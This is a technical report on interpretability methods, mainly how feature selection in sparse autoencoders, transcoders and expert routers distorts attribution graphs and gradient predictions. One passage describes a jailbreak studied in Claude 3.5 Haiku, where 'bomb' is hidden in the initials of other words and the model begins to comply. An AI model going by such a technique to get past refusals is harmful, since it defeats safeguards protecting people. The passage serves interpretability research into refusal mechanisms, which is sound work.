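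### Why a swap decodes to too large a change

An SAE reconstructs an activation imperfectly. The reconstruction residual, r, is the activation minus its reconstruction, and an intervention upstream changes it along with the coefficients:

Δy = GΔz + Δr

The test above includes the first term but omits the second, because it keeps the residual from before the intervention. As a check, Li combined the exact coefficients with the residual from after the intervention, which reproduced the true change in the logit difference to within rounding. The exact coefficients' error of 0.269 therefore comes entirely from omitting Δr.

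That term is large because of what the decoder does with a swap. Suppose one feature leaves with coefficient c and another enters with the same coefficient. The decoder removes c times the first direction and adds c times the second, so the decoded change is

c · (g_in − g_out)

If the two features' directions have length 1, the decoded change has length c · √(2 − 2 cos φ), where φ is the angle between them. In the earlier four-score example, feature 3 replaced feature 2 at a coefficient of 3. If their directions are orthogonal, the decoded change has length 3√2 ≈ 4.24. If the cosine between them is 0.9, the length is 3√0.2 ≈ 1.34. Swapping similar features therefore produces a smaller change, but the length doesn't depend on the size of the intervention in either case.

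The model's own activation has no such jump. Suppose the intervention moves it by a vector of length 0.5. In the orthogonal case, the residual must then change by a vector of length at least 4.24 − 0.5 = 3.74, and this change nearly cancels the decoded change. Holding the old residual fixed removes that cancellation, so the model receives the full decoded change of length 4.24.

Li proves a lower bound for a swap of one feature for another when at least k scores are positive before and after. The decoded change on the two features has length at least

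cₖ · ‖g_in − g_out‖ − 3R

where cₖ is the cutoff and R is the largest change in any downstream score. As the intervention shrinks, R goes to zero, and the first term remains. A small cutoff or two nearly parallel directions can make it small, but a gentler intervention can't.

Among interventions that changed the selection on the public TopK pairs, the decoded change on the entering and leaving features was typically 1.25 to 1.72 times as long as the model's entire activation change. Its component along the model's change was only 21% to 29% as long as that change, so most of it pointed in other directions. On the ReLU pair, the decoded change on the features that crossed zero was about 0.045 times as long as the activation change.

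The standard graph leaves out both the jumps and the change in the residual. These two omissions largely offset each other, which probably explains why the graph predicts the output fairly well despite its poor coefficients. The errors in the table fit this explanation. The margin graph's error is 1.8 times the standard graph's when a feature is removed, 2.1 times when it is halved and 3.0 times when it is scaled by 0.9. The ratio should grow as the interventions get milder, because the jumps don't shrink with them. The 3.0 figure is based on only 566 interventions, the ones at that strength whose effect was still above the floor.

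*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) looks for circuits, the subsets of a model's parts that carry out a task, using an SAE after each of 26 layers. It also holds the residual fixed, at its value on the unmodified input, so that inserting the SAEs doesn't by itself alter the output. This suits an intervention on an SAE's own coefficients, where the experimenter decides what else to leave alone. But when the change comes from an earlier layer, the residual would have changed too, and freezing it turns a change in how the SAE describes the activation into a large change in what the model receives. The SAEs in that study use JumpReLU thresholds, so a feature that crosses its threshold changes the decoded activation by the threshold times the feature's direction, and no paired feature offsets the change. Li didn't measure how much of this change the residual cancels.

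### Chained predictions

An explanation that runs through several layers needs several steps, each of which can lose the residual. Li tested this on Pythia-70M with an intervention at layer 3 and predictions at layer 5. A chain first predicts the change in the layer-4 coefficients and decodes it into an activation change. It then multiplies that change by the next block's derivatives and converts the result into layer-5 coefficients.

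| What passes through layer 4 | Relative error at layer 5 |
|---|---|
| Decoded coefficients from the standard graph | 0.884 |
| Decoded coefficients from the margin graph | 0.999 |
| Decoded exact coefficients | 0.996 |
| Activation change predicted from derivatives | 0.053 |
| Exact activation change | 0.029 |

The first three chains do little or no better than predicting no change. Comparing the third and fifth rows shows why. Both start from a correct account of layer 4 and use the same derivatives for the second block, and they differ only in whether they include the change in the layer-4 residual.

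Li recommends carrying the activation change through all the blocks and applying an SAE only at the last one. This gives the right coefficients at the end of the path without identifying the features in the middle, which is often the reason for drawing a graph. A path through named layer-4 features may look like a complete mechanism even though the decoded features alone don't transmit the effect.

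### Transfer between training seeds

If the dictionary partly determines which features switch, the boundary should be in different places for a second dictionary trained on the same model. Li's eight newly trained pairs allow this comparison. Six runs start from different random seeds, and the other two share a starting point but use the training data in different orders.

Two runs rarely learn the same features. At layer 3, only about 20% of one run's features had a close copy, with a cosine above 0.9, in a run from another seed. Li therefore writes each feature direction of run A as a combination of up to 32 directions of run B, with no negative weights, and does the same for the encoder rows:

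D_A ≈ D_B M and E_A ≈ N E_B

Both runs describe the same model, so the block's derivative matrix J is the same for both. If the two approximations were exact, the graph of run A would follow from the graph of run B:

W_A = E_A J D_A = N E_B J D_B M = N W_B M

Li scores the transfer as 1 minus the ratio of the squared error to the squared size of the graph. A perfect transfer scores 1 and an empty graph scores 0.

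On the whole graph, including unselected features, the combinations scored 0.57 between seeds, compared with 0.22 for pairing features one to one. Combinations of 32 vectors are flexible, so some of that score could come from fitting alone. A control that rotated the target's vectors at random scored 0.13, which suggests that most of the score does not. The fit was uneven, meeting Li's tolerance for 71% of the upstream decoder directions but only 24% of the downstream encoder rows.

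An attribution graph normally keeps only selected features. On the links between A's selected features, the transfer scored 0.85 using all of B's features, but 0.47 using only B's selected features. When only the order of the training data was changed, the score fell nearly as much, from 0.85 to 0.51.

So B contains most of A's graph, but B's selection at the same word leaves out much of it. To locate the missing part, Li restored B's unselected features in order, starting with those nearest the cutoff. Restoring the nearest tenth recovered 73% of the drop between seeds, compared with 11% for a random tenth.

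The missing weight concentrates towards the cutoff, but the experiment doesn't show that only a few features account for it. Li concludes that this weight lies on features just below the cutoff, a group that makes up a tenth of the unselected features. Each of these SAEs leaves 16,352 features unselected at a position, so a tenth is about 1,635 features at each layer, roughly 50 times the 32 that TopK selects.

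### Changes in the model or in the dictionary

A selection change could mean that the model has started or stopped representing something, or that its activation has moved smoothly and the dictionary encodes the new position differently. These two interpretations lead to different predictions about the model's output and about other dictionaries.

The size of the jump fits the second reading, because a tiny intervention can swap two nearly tied features while the model's activation hardly changes. The output test also supports this reading, since the margin graph's entering features accounted for only 8% of the true change in the logit difference, measured by how far their contribution lined up with it. The loss in transfer shows that a feature of one run often corresponds to directions in another run that fell outside the top k.

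When a selected downstream feature has a close copy in another training run, TopK selects that copy at the same position in 84% of cases, compared with 8% when Li shuffled the positions, so the selection of such features isn't arbitrary. The 84% figure includes features that score well above the cutoff, so it may overstate the agreement between runs for features near the cutoff, where most of the switching happens.

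The damage done by the entering features is evidence both for and against them. They disturbed the logit difference more than random features of the same size, which would make sense if they pointed in directions that matter for the sentence. The model may well have moved slightly in those directions, with the coefficients exaggerating the movement.

This evidence suggests that the change in a feature's score is a better guide to the model than the jump in its coefficient, because the score varies smoothly with the activation. The claim that removing feature A switches on feature B in the model is stronger if B's score rises, if a matching feature responds in a second SAE, and if the output changes in the way expected from B's direction. Li's experiments test these points on average and do not establish any individual link.

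### Selected features with little effect on the output

TopK ranks features by score, but a large score doesn't guarantee a large effect on the model's output. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) gives an example where the correct answer is "Turkish". Removing the feature that an observational statistic ranked first barely changed that answer's probability. Removing the 23rd-ranked feature raised it from 0.349 to 0.403, even though this changed the activation only a quarter as much as removing the first-ranked feature did.

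Features can differ greatly in how much they affect the model's output. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) used the model's weights to flag features with a coherent meaning, and paired each with an unflagged feature that was active at the same position and had a decoder direction of about the same length. Removing a flagged feature changed the model's next-word probabilities by a median KL divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) of 0.02 to 0.38, compared with 0.0001 to 0.005 for the paired features. Even an influential feature may affect the output differently from prompt to prompt. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang and Chatterjee, 2026) compared the changes that features cause in the logits across prompts and found few features that consistently push the output in one direction.

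An early response to the problem was to train the dictionary differently. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, found that a disturbance to GPT-2's activations could have up to a thousand times more effect in one direction than in another. An ordinary SAE treats reconstruction errors of equal length as equally bad, so it can neglect weak signals that matter a great deal. Their Gradient SAE puts the gradient into the selection rule. It ranks feature i by

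pᵢ · (1 + β · |dᵢ · ∇L(x)|)

where dᵢ is the feature's decoder direction and L is the model's loss on the next token. The k features with the highest ranks keep their ordinary scores as coefficients. Olmo and colleagues set β to 100,000. At layer 7 of GPT-2 small, the derivatives along sampled feature directions averaged between 2 and 3 hundred-thousandths, so the gradient term would typically have counted two to three times as much as the score.

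The Gradient SAEs were trained on about 14 million tokens and compared with ordinary TopK SAEs that also selected 32 features. The share of features that stayed unselected for five consecutive batches was 34% for Gradient SAEs and 43% for TopK SAEs. The steering test added a feature's direction to the activation and measured the rise in probability of the words that the direction promotes most. The average rise was more than five times as large for Gradient SAEs because fewer of their features had no effect. The strongest features of the two kinds were about equally strong. Three human raters found the two kinds similarly easy to interpret.

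The gradient in this rule gives only a first-order estimate of what would happen if a feature were absent. Olmo and colleagues warn that the output may be nearly flat close to a real activation, in which case the gradient provides little information about larger changes. The rule also makes it harder to predict which features would be selected after an intervention. Adding predicted score changes and applying TopK again would no longer be enough, because an intervention can change the ranking by changing ∇L even if every score stays the same. The selection also depends on the actual next token, because the loss does.

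In *Beyond Input Activations*, Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) leave the SAE unchanged and use gradients to rank its active features. Their method, GradSAE, multiplies each feature's coefficient by the derivative of the answer's logit with respect to that coefficient, then averages over the prompt. This is attribution patching with removal as the intervention. They tested it on an SAE at layer 9 of Gemma 2 9B Instruct, using reading-comprehension questions that the model had answered correctly. They then zeroed the top-ranked features, and the table gives the percentage of answers that still matched exactly.

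| Features zeroed | Ranked by coefficient | Ranked by GradSAE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.8 | 80.5 |
| 10 | 91.8 | 51.2 |
| 20 | 85.5 | 39.5 |
| 30 | 75.4 | 37.8 |
| Half the number active at the last token | 53.4 | 30.6 |

Zeroing the features that GradSAE ranked lowest left at least 98% of the answers intact. The gradient therefore ranks active features by importance much better than their coefficients do, and interventions confirm the ranking for groups of features.

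Steering worked far less well. Shu and colleagues replaced the most influential features for one question with those for another question about the same passage, then checked whether the model answered the second question. With ten features swapped, it did so in 8.0% of cases, compared with 4.6% when they chose features by coefficient. Swapping more features lowered the rate. The experiment supports their view that influential features steer better, but the rates are too low to count as reliable control.

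GradSAE also gives every inactive feature an influence of zero, because its formula multiplies by the feature's coefficient, which is zero when the feature is inactive. It can find active features that hardly matter, but it cannot rank the inactive ones that an intervention might switch on.

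## Attribution graphs between active transcoder features

Attribution graphs trace how features in all of a model's layers combine to produce one word. Like GradSAE, they cannot rank inactive features, because they contain only the features that are active on the prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed a version at Anthropic, described in *Circuit Tracing*, and applied it to an 18-layer research model and the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Several other groups have since re-implemented it.

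### Transcoders

An SAE describes the activation at one place in a model, not the feedforward layer that turns one activation into the next, so following a feature through that layer requires the derivative of a nonlinear function. A transcoder replaces the layer. Farnik and colleagues describe it as a much wider feedforward network with a sparse hidden layer, trained to reproduce the original layer's output from the same input. Each hidden unit is a feature, with an encoder row that reads from the layer's input and a decoder direction that writes to its output.

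Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each of its features reads the residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output, at one layer. It can then write to the feedforward output of that layer and of every later one. If x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the coefficients and the reconstructed output are

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ D(m→ℓ) a(m), summed over all layers m ≤ ℓ

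A per-layer transcoder keeps only the term with m = ℓ. When a model builds up the same concept over several layers, a CLT can represent it with one feature, while per-layer transcoders need one at each layer. CLT graphs are therefore smaller.

The largest CLT for the research model has 10 million features, of which about 88 are active per token. When it replaced all the feedforward layers, the model's most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. The largest CLT for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active per token.

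### A linear model of one prompt

A replacement model that changes the answer half the time can't be used to explain a particular answer, so for each prompt Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model that reproduces the original model's computation exactly on that prompt. They add the transcoder's reconstruction error back as a constant at every layer and position. They also keep the attention patterns, which determine how much each word position draws from earlier ones, and the normalization layers' denominators fixed at their original values.

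The only nonlinear step left is each feature's own threshold. The computation between one feature's coefficient and another's score now only adds vectors and multiplies them by fixed matrices.

The graph's nodes are the active features, the prompt's token embeddings, the reconstruction errors and the output logits. The edge from source s to target t has the weight

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

where a_s is the source's coefficient and w(s→t), the virtual weight, is the derivative of the target's score with respect to that coefficient. The derivative uses stop-gradients, which make the differentiation software treat a quantity as a constant. For two features, it works out as

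w(s→t) = Σ d_s(ℓ)ᵀ J(ℓ→t) e_t, summed over ℓ from the source's layer to the one before the target's

Here d_s(ℓ) is the direction the source writes at layer ℓ, and e_t is the target's encoder row. The matrix J sums every path from the source to the target through residual connections and attention heads, with the attention patterns fixed.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) computes the edges for per-layer transcoders in the same way. It injects a gradient at the target's input and propagates it backwards, blocking it from passing through other features. An edge therefore measures only a direct effect, and an effect that runs through a third feature appears as a path of two edges.

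Li computed J by differentiating a real block, whose curvature made the predicted scores approximate. Ameisen and colleagues removed the curvature, so their J gives exact edges for the local replacement model, but that model may not respond to a change as the original does.

Freezing attention can leave the part of the computation that matters out of the graph. One prompt asked in what year World War II ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traced the answer "B" to the label on the correct option, but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because attention carried out that step. A later update in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series of interpretability papers, introduced a way to decompose attention as well.

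### The sum and the threshold

With everything else linear, a feature's score is exactly the sum of its incoming edges:

h_t = Σ A(s→t), summed over all sources s

This follows because the residual stream at the target's position is a sum of embeddings, decoded features and errors, some of which arrived through fixed attention. Multiplying each term by the target's encoder row gives one number for each source. Some transcoders, including those in *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training CLTs, also have an encoder bias, which adds a constant.

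The sum gives the score, but the coefficient also depends on the threshold, which isn't in the graph.

| | Feature X | Feature Y |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming edges | 1.1, 0.7, 0.3, −0.4 | 3.0, 0.2, −2.6 |
| Score | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Coefficient | 1.7 | 0 |
| Source removed | the one with edge 0.3 | the one with edge −2.6 |
| Score after removal | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| Coefficient after removal | 0 | 3.2 |

X appears in the graph with an incoming edge of 0.3. X's margin is only 0.2, so removing the source of that edge switches X off and removes everything X contributes downstream, even though the edge looks minor. Y doesn't appear in the graph because the method computes edges only into active features, although the same formula would also give the edges that sum to Y's score.

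Each feature's threshold is a known parameter of the transcoder, so a graph could easily display the missing margin beside the score of every feature it already includes.

TopK transcoders need extra handling because a rise in one feature's score can push another feature out of the selection. A joint report by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, EleutherAI, Goodfire, Google DeepMind and Decode found that JumpReLU, ReLU and TopK are all reasonable choices for transcoders, and that JumpReLU is the best for cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). In 2026 Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, announced that the open-source circuit-tracer library had added support for TopK transcoders. Lindsey and colleagues also tried a TopK rule that ranks the features of all layers together, so a rise in a late feature's score can remove an early feature from the selection. No edge can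 represent this effect, because edges run only from earlier layers to later ones.

### Features suppressed by a familiar name

Feature Y has a counterpart in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked to name, in one word, the sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologises and says it can't find a record of him. The graph for that apology contains a group of "can't answer" features. They receive positive input from features that respond to almost any exchange between a user and an assistant, and from features for unfamiliar names. This suggests that the model declines by default.

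When the question is about Michael Jordan, the model answers "Basketball". The "can't answer" features are now inactive or much weaker because features for known people and known answers have negative edges into them. A default graph for "Basketball" omits the inactive features and the negative edges into them, so it can show how "Jordan" and "sport" lead to "basketball" but not why the model didn't decline.

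Anthropic's researchers found the suppression by taking the "can't answer" features from the Batkin graph and computing the edges into them on the Jordan prompt. Interventions supported the result. Strengthening the known-answer features on the Batkin prompt made the model name a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Weakening them on the Jordan prompt sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical". However, activating the unfamiliar-name features on the Jordan prompt didn't produce a refusal, and the interventions that worked were large compared with the features' ordinary coefficients. The suppression is therefore well supported, but it's probably only part of the mechanism.

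A feature can also be inactive because it gets too little positive input. In one jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals, the user hid the word "bomb" in the initials of four other words. Haiku spelled the word out and began to comply, and the graph couldn't show why it didn't refuse at once. The researchers set a "make a bomb" feature on that word to ten times the value it had later in the reply. This activated "harmful request" features and could make the model refuse immediately. The refusal needed an input that was absent, so removing an active feature might not have revealed the missing input.

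### Looking for suppressed features

Comparing prompts works when the researcher can guess which contrast matters, but it leaves out features that are inactive on both prompts. Ameisen and colleagues point out that adding inactive features by hand loses some of the attribution method's main advantage, which is that it needs no hypothesis.

They suggest another approach, which they didn't test: ablate the active features and collect the inactive ones that are only "one ablation away" from being active. In the notation above, removing source s switches on feature t through its direct edge if

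−A(s→t) > θ_t − h_t

The right-hand side is how far the score falls below the threshold. For Y it is 0.9, and the negative edge of 2.6 is larger, so Y qualifies.

Ablating a single feature misses suppression that two features share. Suppose Y had negative edges of −2.6 from two sources instead of one. Its score would be −2, and removing either source would raise it only to 0.6. This may well happen in practice, since both known-person and known-answer features suppress the "can't answer" features.

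Computing the edges into every inactive feature would take a great deal of compute, because each target needs its own backward pass and a large CLT has tens of millions of features. Ablation needs less. Ablating an active feature takes one forward pass, and encoding the resulting activations gives the score of every feature at once, so the number of passes depends on how many features are active. But the search would also return features that switch on with little effect on the answer. Most of Li's removals changed the selection, yet the entering features accounted for little of the change in the output. Candidates would therefore need a second test of their effect on the answer.

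Averaging over many prompts doesn't solve the problem. Virtual weights exist for all pairs of features, but many large ones connect features that never occur together and so have no effect in practice. Ameisen and colleagues filter them out by weighting each one by how often the two features are active together:

V′(i→j) = V(i→j) · E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ]

V is the virtual weight through the residual stream alone, and E is an average over text. If feature i always keeps feature j inactive, then aᵢaⱼ is always zero, so V′ is zero too, no matter how negative V is. The filter therefore removes the most effective suppressors, and Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that it handles inhibition poorly.

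Later pipelines mostly keep the restriction to active features. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses only active features as feature nodes and freezes the ReLUs along with attention and normalization, so the selection is fixed by construction. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* saves memory by computing edges for at most the 7,500 most influential feature nodes, but this can't add a suppressed feature.

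*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) does find suppressed features, again using a contrast, here between a model's ordinary state and one in which the researchers have injected the representation of a concept. Some transcoder features, called "gates", are active in the ordinary state and suppressed after the injection. One gate responds to text leading up to an emphatic "no". The paper hypothesises that suppressing the gates makes the model's answers more assertive.

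Another problem is that an absent feature may be one that would have suppressed the output. *What is Missing?* (2026) studies image classifiers in which a concept's absence counts as evidence for a class. Ordinary attribution can reveal inhibition only by concepts present in the image. The paper therefore also computes attributions for the same class on images of other classes, where the inhibiting concept may be present and receive a negative score. For the Batkin prompt, this would mean examining other names to find the known-person features whose absence allows the apology. The paper warns that a negative attribution doesn't by itself prove that absence matters, because attributions can be noisy.

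### How the graphs compare with interventions

Among active features, the graphs often predict the effects of interventions well. For the sum 36 + 59, Haiku's graph shows one pathway for the last digit and another for the rough size of the answer. Setting the features for the final 6 to the negative of their original values disrupted the first pathway and left the second mostly intact. The answer changed from 95 to 98, which has the same last digit as 9 + 9. Suppressing the 9 did not fit this pattern, because it gave 91 rather than the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest.

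To test the graphs more systematically, Ameisen and colleagues calculate one feature's total influence on another. They take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If M is the resulting matrix, the strengths of all paths add up to

B = M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

They then ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured the relative change in each downstream feature. The Spearman correlation between influence and change was 0.72, where 1 means that both rank the feature pairs in the same order. Influence also predicted the effect of an ablation on the model's output better than direct edges or the features' coefficients did.

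The comparison covers only features that were already in the graph, because it divides each change by the target's original coefficient, which is zero for an inactive feature. A feature that an ablation switches on therefore doesn't count against the graph, although one that it switches off can. The test also uses absolute values, so it doesn't check whether an edge has the right sign.

Some agreement between the graph and interventions is also guaranteed by the method. With attention frozen, an intervention that extends up to the target's layer must reproduce the direct edge, so Ameisen and colleagues say that experimenters get the first step "for free". The experiment therefore tests whether the later steps follow. They mention that initially inactive components could dampen an ablation's effect, in which case the assumption of a fixed selection would fail.

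A second test applies the same perturbation to the local replacement model and the original model, then compares the resulting changes in their activations. One layer later, these changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The difference in direction is enough to account for this error, since two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have a relative squared error of 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4. Over further layers, the direction gets gradually worse and the size of the change can become badly wrong.

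Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the errors in size come from normalization. The original model divides a larger activation by a larger denominator, which dampens the increase, while the local replacement model keeps the old denominator. Ignoring newly active features can't explain this gap, because the test reapplies the thresholds and features can switch on. Frozen attention can't explain it either, because the test freezes attention in both models.

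Selection could also contribute to the 0.4 through jumps in the decoded output when features cross their thresholds. The local replacement model holds the reconstruction error constant, as Li's output test did, so nothing cancels these jumps. Nobody has measured how much of the 0.4 comes from them. Part of it may be unrelated to switching, because a transcoder trained on ordinary activations can respond to perturbed activations differently from the layer it imitates.

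Other gaps in the graphs come from error nodes, which have no incoming edges, so a path traced backward stops when it reaches one. In the graph for an obfuscated request for malware, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. Adding inactive features wouldn't recover that path unless the dictionary had a feature for the missing step.

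### Shallow circuits in place of deep ones

Even a transcoder that reproduces every output perfectly may compute it by different steps than the original model. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares this to sorting, where many algorithms produce the same sorted list. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) gives an example in a small network whose workings are known.

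The network computes whether a differs from b and c also differs from d, where each input is +1 or −1. Its first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

Either e or f equals 1 when a and b differ, and both are 0 otherwise. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer combines them:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

The result is 1 only if both pairs differ, so the computation takes two steps.

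A CLT trained on all 16 possible inputs reconstructed both layers perfectly. With enough sparsity pressure, it never activated a second-layer feature. Instead, eight first-layer features produced the whole reconstruction, acting as a lookup table. Four of them each detected one of the input combinations for which the answer is 1, and wrote the outputs of both layers at once. Per-layer transcoders preserved the two-step computation, with second-layer features that read e, f, g and h.

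Intervening on e distinguishes the two accounts. For the inputs 1, −1, 1, −1, the values of e, g and i are all 1. Setting e to 0 in the real network lowers i to 0, as that network's derivative predicts. The CLT has no route from e to i, so a graph built on it predicts no change. The graph's derivatives are correct for the CLT, and it doesn't wrongly hold any selection fixed. Adding inactive features wouldn't help, because the CLT never learned a feature for the second step.

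The training penalty encourages this shortcut because it scales with the length of each active feature's concatenated decoder vectors. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a joint length of √4 = 2, while four separate features, one for each layer, would have a total length of 4. Writing to another layer with an already active feature therefore adds less to the penalty than activating a new feature there.

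The evidence from real language models is less direct. On GPT-2, a CLT had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. On Gemma 2 2B, the first two layers made nearly all the contribution to the output in CLT graphs, while in per-layer graphs the contribution grew steadily with depth.

The two tools also gave different explanations of how Gemma continues the MIT licence with "sell". The per-layer graph included general features for lists of present-tense verbs, while the CLT graph looked like pure memorisation. Weakening the verb features changed "sell" to "selling", and the intervention also worked on an invented licence. This favours the per-layer account, but nobody knows the true circuit, and the paper calls its evidence from language models preliminary.

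This trade-off was already partly visible in the first results on CLTs. On a prompt asking for Copenhagen's country, Ameisen and colleagues found a chain of seven Copenhagen features in the per-layer graph, which the CLT merged into first-layer features. They considered the merged version easier to read but noted that it hid an exchange between Copenhagen and Denmark features that the model may actually perform. Lindsey and colleagues found that CLTs generally did better than per-layer transcoders on the replacement score, which measures how much of the influence on the output runs through features instead of error nodes. A lookup table can also score well on that measure, so this result doesn't contradict the finding about shallow circuits.

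Building the graph from the model's own neurons avoids the question of whether a learned feature matches a real step in the model's computation. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, and use gradients to trace circuits through the neurons. Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons clearly worse than transcoders on all their measures, but they had set the neurons' small values to zero. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined attribution graphs from nine public transcoders and found that about 38% or more of the late-layer features in each were essentially single neurons. When such a feature switches on, the matching neuron has probably become active too, so the switch is less likely to be an artefact of the transcoder.

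### Jacobian sparse autoencoders

Farnik and colleagues keep the original feedforward layer and make the links between their paired TopK SAEs sparse. Those links are the derivatives of the function from the input SAE's coefficients to the output SAE's:

f_s = e_y ∘ f ∘ d_x ∘ τ_k

Reading from right to left, it applies TopK to the input coefficients, decodes them, runs the layer f and encodes the result. The first TopK leaves the coefficients as they are, since only k of them are nonzero. Its purpose is to make the derivative with respect to every unselected input zero. The training loss then adds a penalty on the k × k derivatives that remain:

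(λ / k²) · Σ |∂s_y,i / ∂s_x,j|

Because the matrix is so small, training a pair this way took only about twice as long as training one ordinary SAE. In tests, the derivatives were much sparser on trained models than on the same models with random weights, which suggests that the sparsity reflects something the model has learned.

Farnik and colleagues considered the objection that an input with a small derivative might still have a large effect. They subtracted 1 from input coefficients, whose median was 2.5, and compared the change in each selected output with its derivative. The two nearly matched in 97.7% of 10 million pairs. Many of the nonlinear cases had the shape of a JumpReLU, as a TopK coefficient does when its score passes a fixed cutoff.

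The 97.7% is a share of pairs, and each intervention involves many pairs. With k = 32, a failure rate of 2.3% means about 0.7 mispredicted outputs per changed input. That rate is compatible with Li's finding that most removals change the selection, because one feature dropping out affects only one pair in 32.

The test also omits output features that the intervention would switch on, because Farnik and colleagues sampled only pairs of active features. The penalty omits them too, so training does not encourage sparsity in the links through which an input feature keeps an output feature below the cutoff.

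## Integrated gradients through expert routing

Unlike an SAE or a transcoder, a mixture-of-experts router is part of the model, so the model's own output can jump when the router selects different experts. The router may switch experts many times along the path that integrated gradients follows from the baseline to the input. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, measured how far the sum of the resulting attributions is from the change in output.

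### How a router chooses experts

In a mixture-of-experts layer, the experts are separate feedforward networks that together take the place of a transformer's single feedforward layer. The router gives expert i a score that depends linearly on the activation x:

sᵢ = wᵢ · x + bᵢ

It selects the k experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, each multiplied by a gate weight:

y = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x), summed over the selected experts

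gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

Routers differ in which experts they include in the sum in the denominator. *ReMoE* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2024) describes a version that includes all of them, so the selected experts' weights add up to less than 1. *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that includes only the selected experts.

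Nguyen's main test model is OLMoE-1B-7B, an open language model. According to *Leveraging Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models for Efficient Language Adaptation* (2026), each of its mixture-of-experts layers has 64 experts and uses 8 for each token, which allows about 4.4 billion different sets of experts per layer. The hard selection saves compute because the model runs only the selected experts. *OLMoE* (2024) reports that the model has 7 billion parameters but uses only about 1 billion for each token.

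Routing therefore involves a discrete choice of which experts run and a continuous weighting of their outputs. Derivatives describe the weighting. If the denominator covers all the experts, even an unselected expert's score has a nonzero derivative, because raising it lowers the selected experts' weights. But this derivative doesn't depend on what the unselected expert would have produced, so it doesn't indicate what would happen if that expert were selected.

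At a switch, the entering expert j and the leaving expert i have equal scores and so the same gate weight g. The layer's output jumps by

g · (Eⱼ(x) − Eᵢ(x))

Wang and colleagues give an example with two experts and k = 1. When the softmax values move from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51), the gate weights go from (0.51, 0) to (0, 0.51). They propose a router that uses ReLU instead of TopK, so that an expert's weight shrinks to zero before the expert drops out and the output doesn't jump.

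Tran Huu and colleagues show the jump in a small trained image model that selects 4 of 32 experts. They moved an activation across a boundary in smaller and smaller steps, and the difference in output did not shrink to zero. They chose the point for its large jump, so the experiment doesn't show the typical size of a jump.

*Routing Drift Alone Does Not Diagnose Failure in Merged MoE LLMs* (2026) gives some evidence on size in models made by merging others. It compares the experts that the merged model selects with those that a source model selects for the same activation. The outputs of entering and leaving experts were almost orthogonal, and even the most similar pair had an average cosine of only 0.04 to 0.10, depending on the setting. The layer's total outputs under the two sets were much closer, with average cosines of 0.90 to 0.98. Shared experts explain part of this, but random sets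 with the same overlap and gate weights gave cosines that were 0.11 to 0.15 lower.

A switch can thus bring in a very different expert and still change the layer's output only moderately. The change isn't negligible, though, since two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.9 differ by about 45% of that length.

### The change that gradients leave out

Let G(α) be the output at the point a fraction α of the way from the baseline x′ to the input x, and let the router switch experts at α₁, α₂ and so on. Between two switches G is continuous, so the fundamental theorem of calculus holds on each stretch. Adding the stretches together gives

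F(x) − F(x′) = ∫₀¹ G′(α) dα + Σⱼ [G(αⱼ⁺) − G(αⱼ⁻)]

where G(αⱼ⁻) and G(αⱼ⁺) are the outputs just before and just after switch j. By the chain rule, the integral equals the sum of the attributions. The attributions therefore miss exactly the sum of the jumps.

The two-score network from the start of the report gives a numerical example of this. One score stays at 2 while the other, t, rises from 0 to 3. The network keeps only the larger score and computes y = z₁ + 3z₂.

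| Part of the path | y before | y after | Change in y | Change that gradients capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t from 0 to 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| The switch at t = 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| t from 2 to 3 | 6 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Whole path | 2 | 9 | 7 | 3 |

Integrated gradients give t an attribution of 3, although raising t changed the output by 7. Jumps in opposite directions would cancel in the sum, so the shortfall can be small even if the path had many switches.

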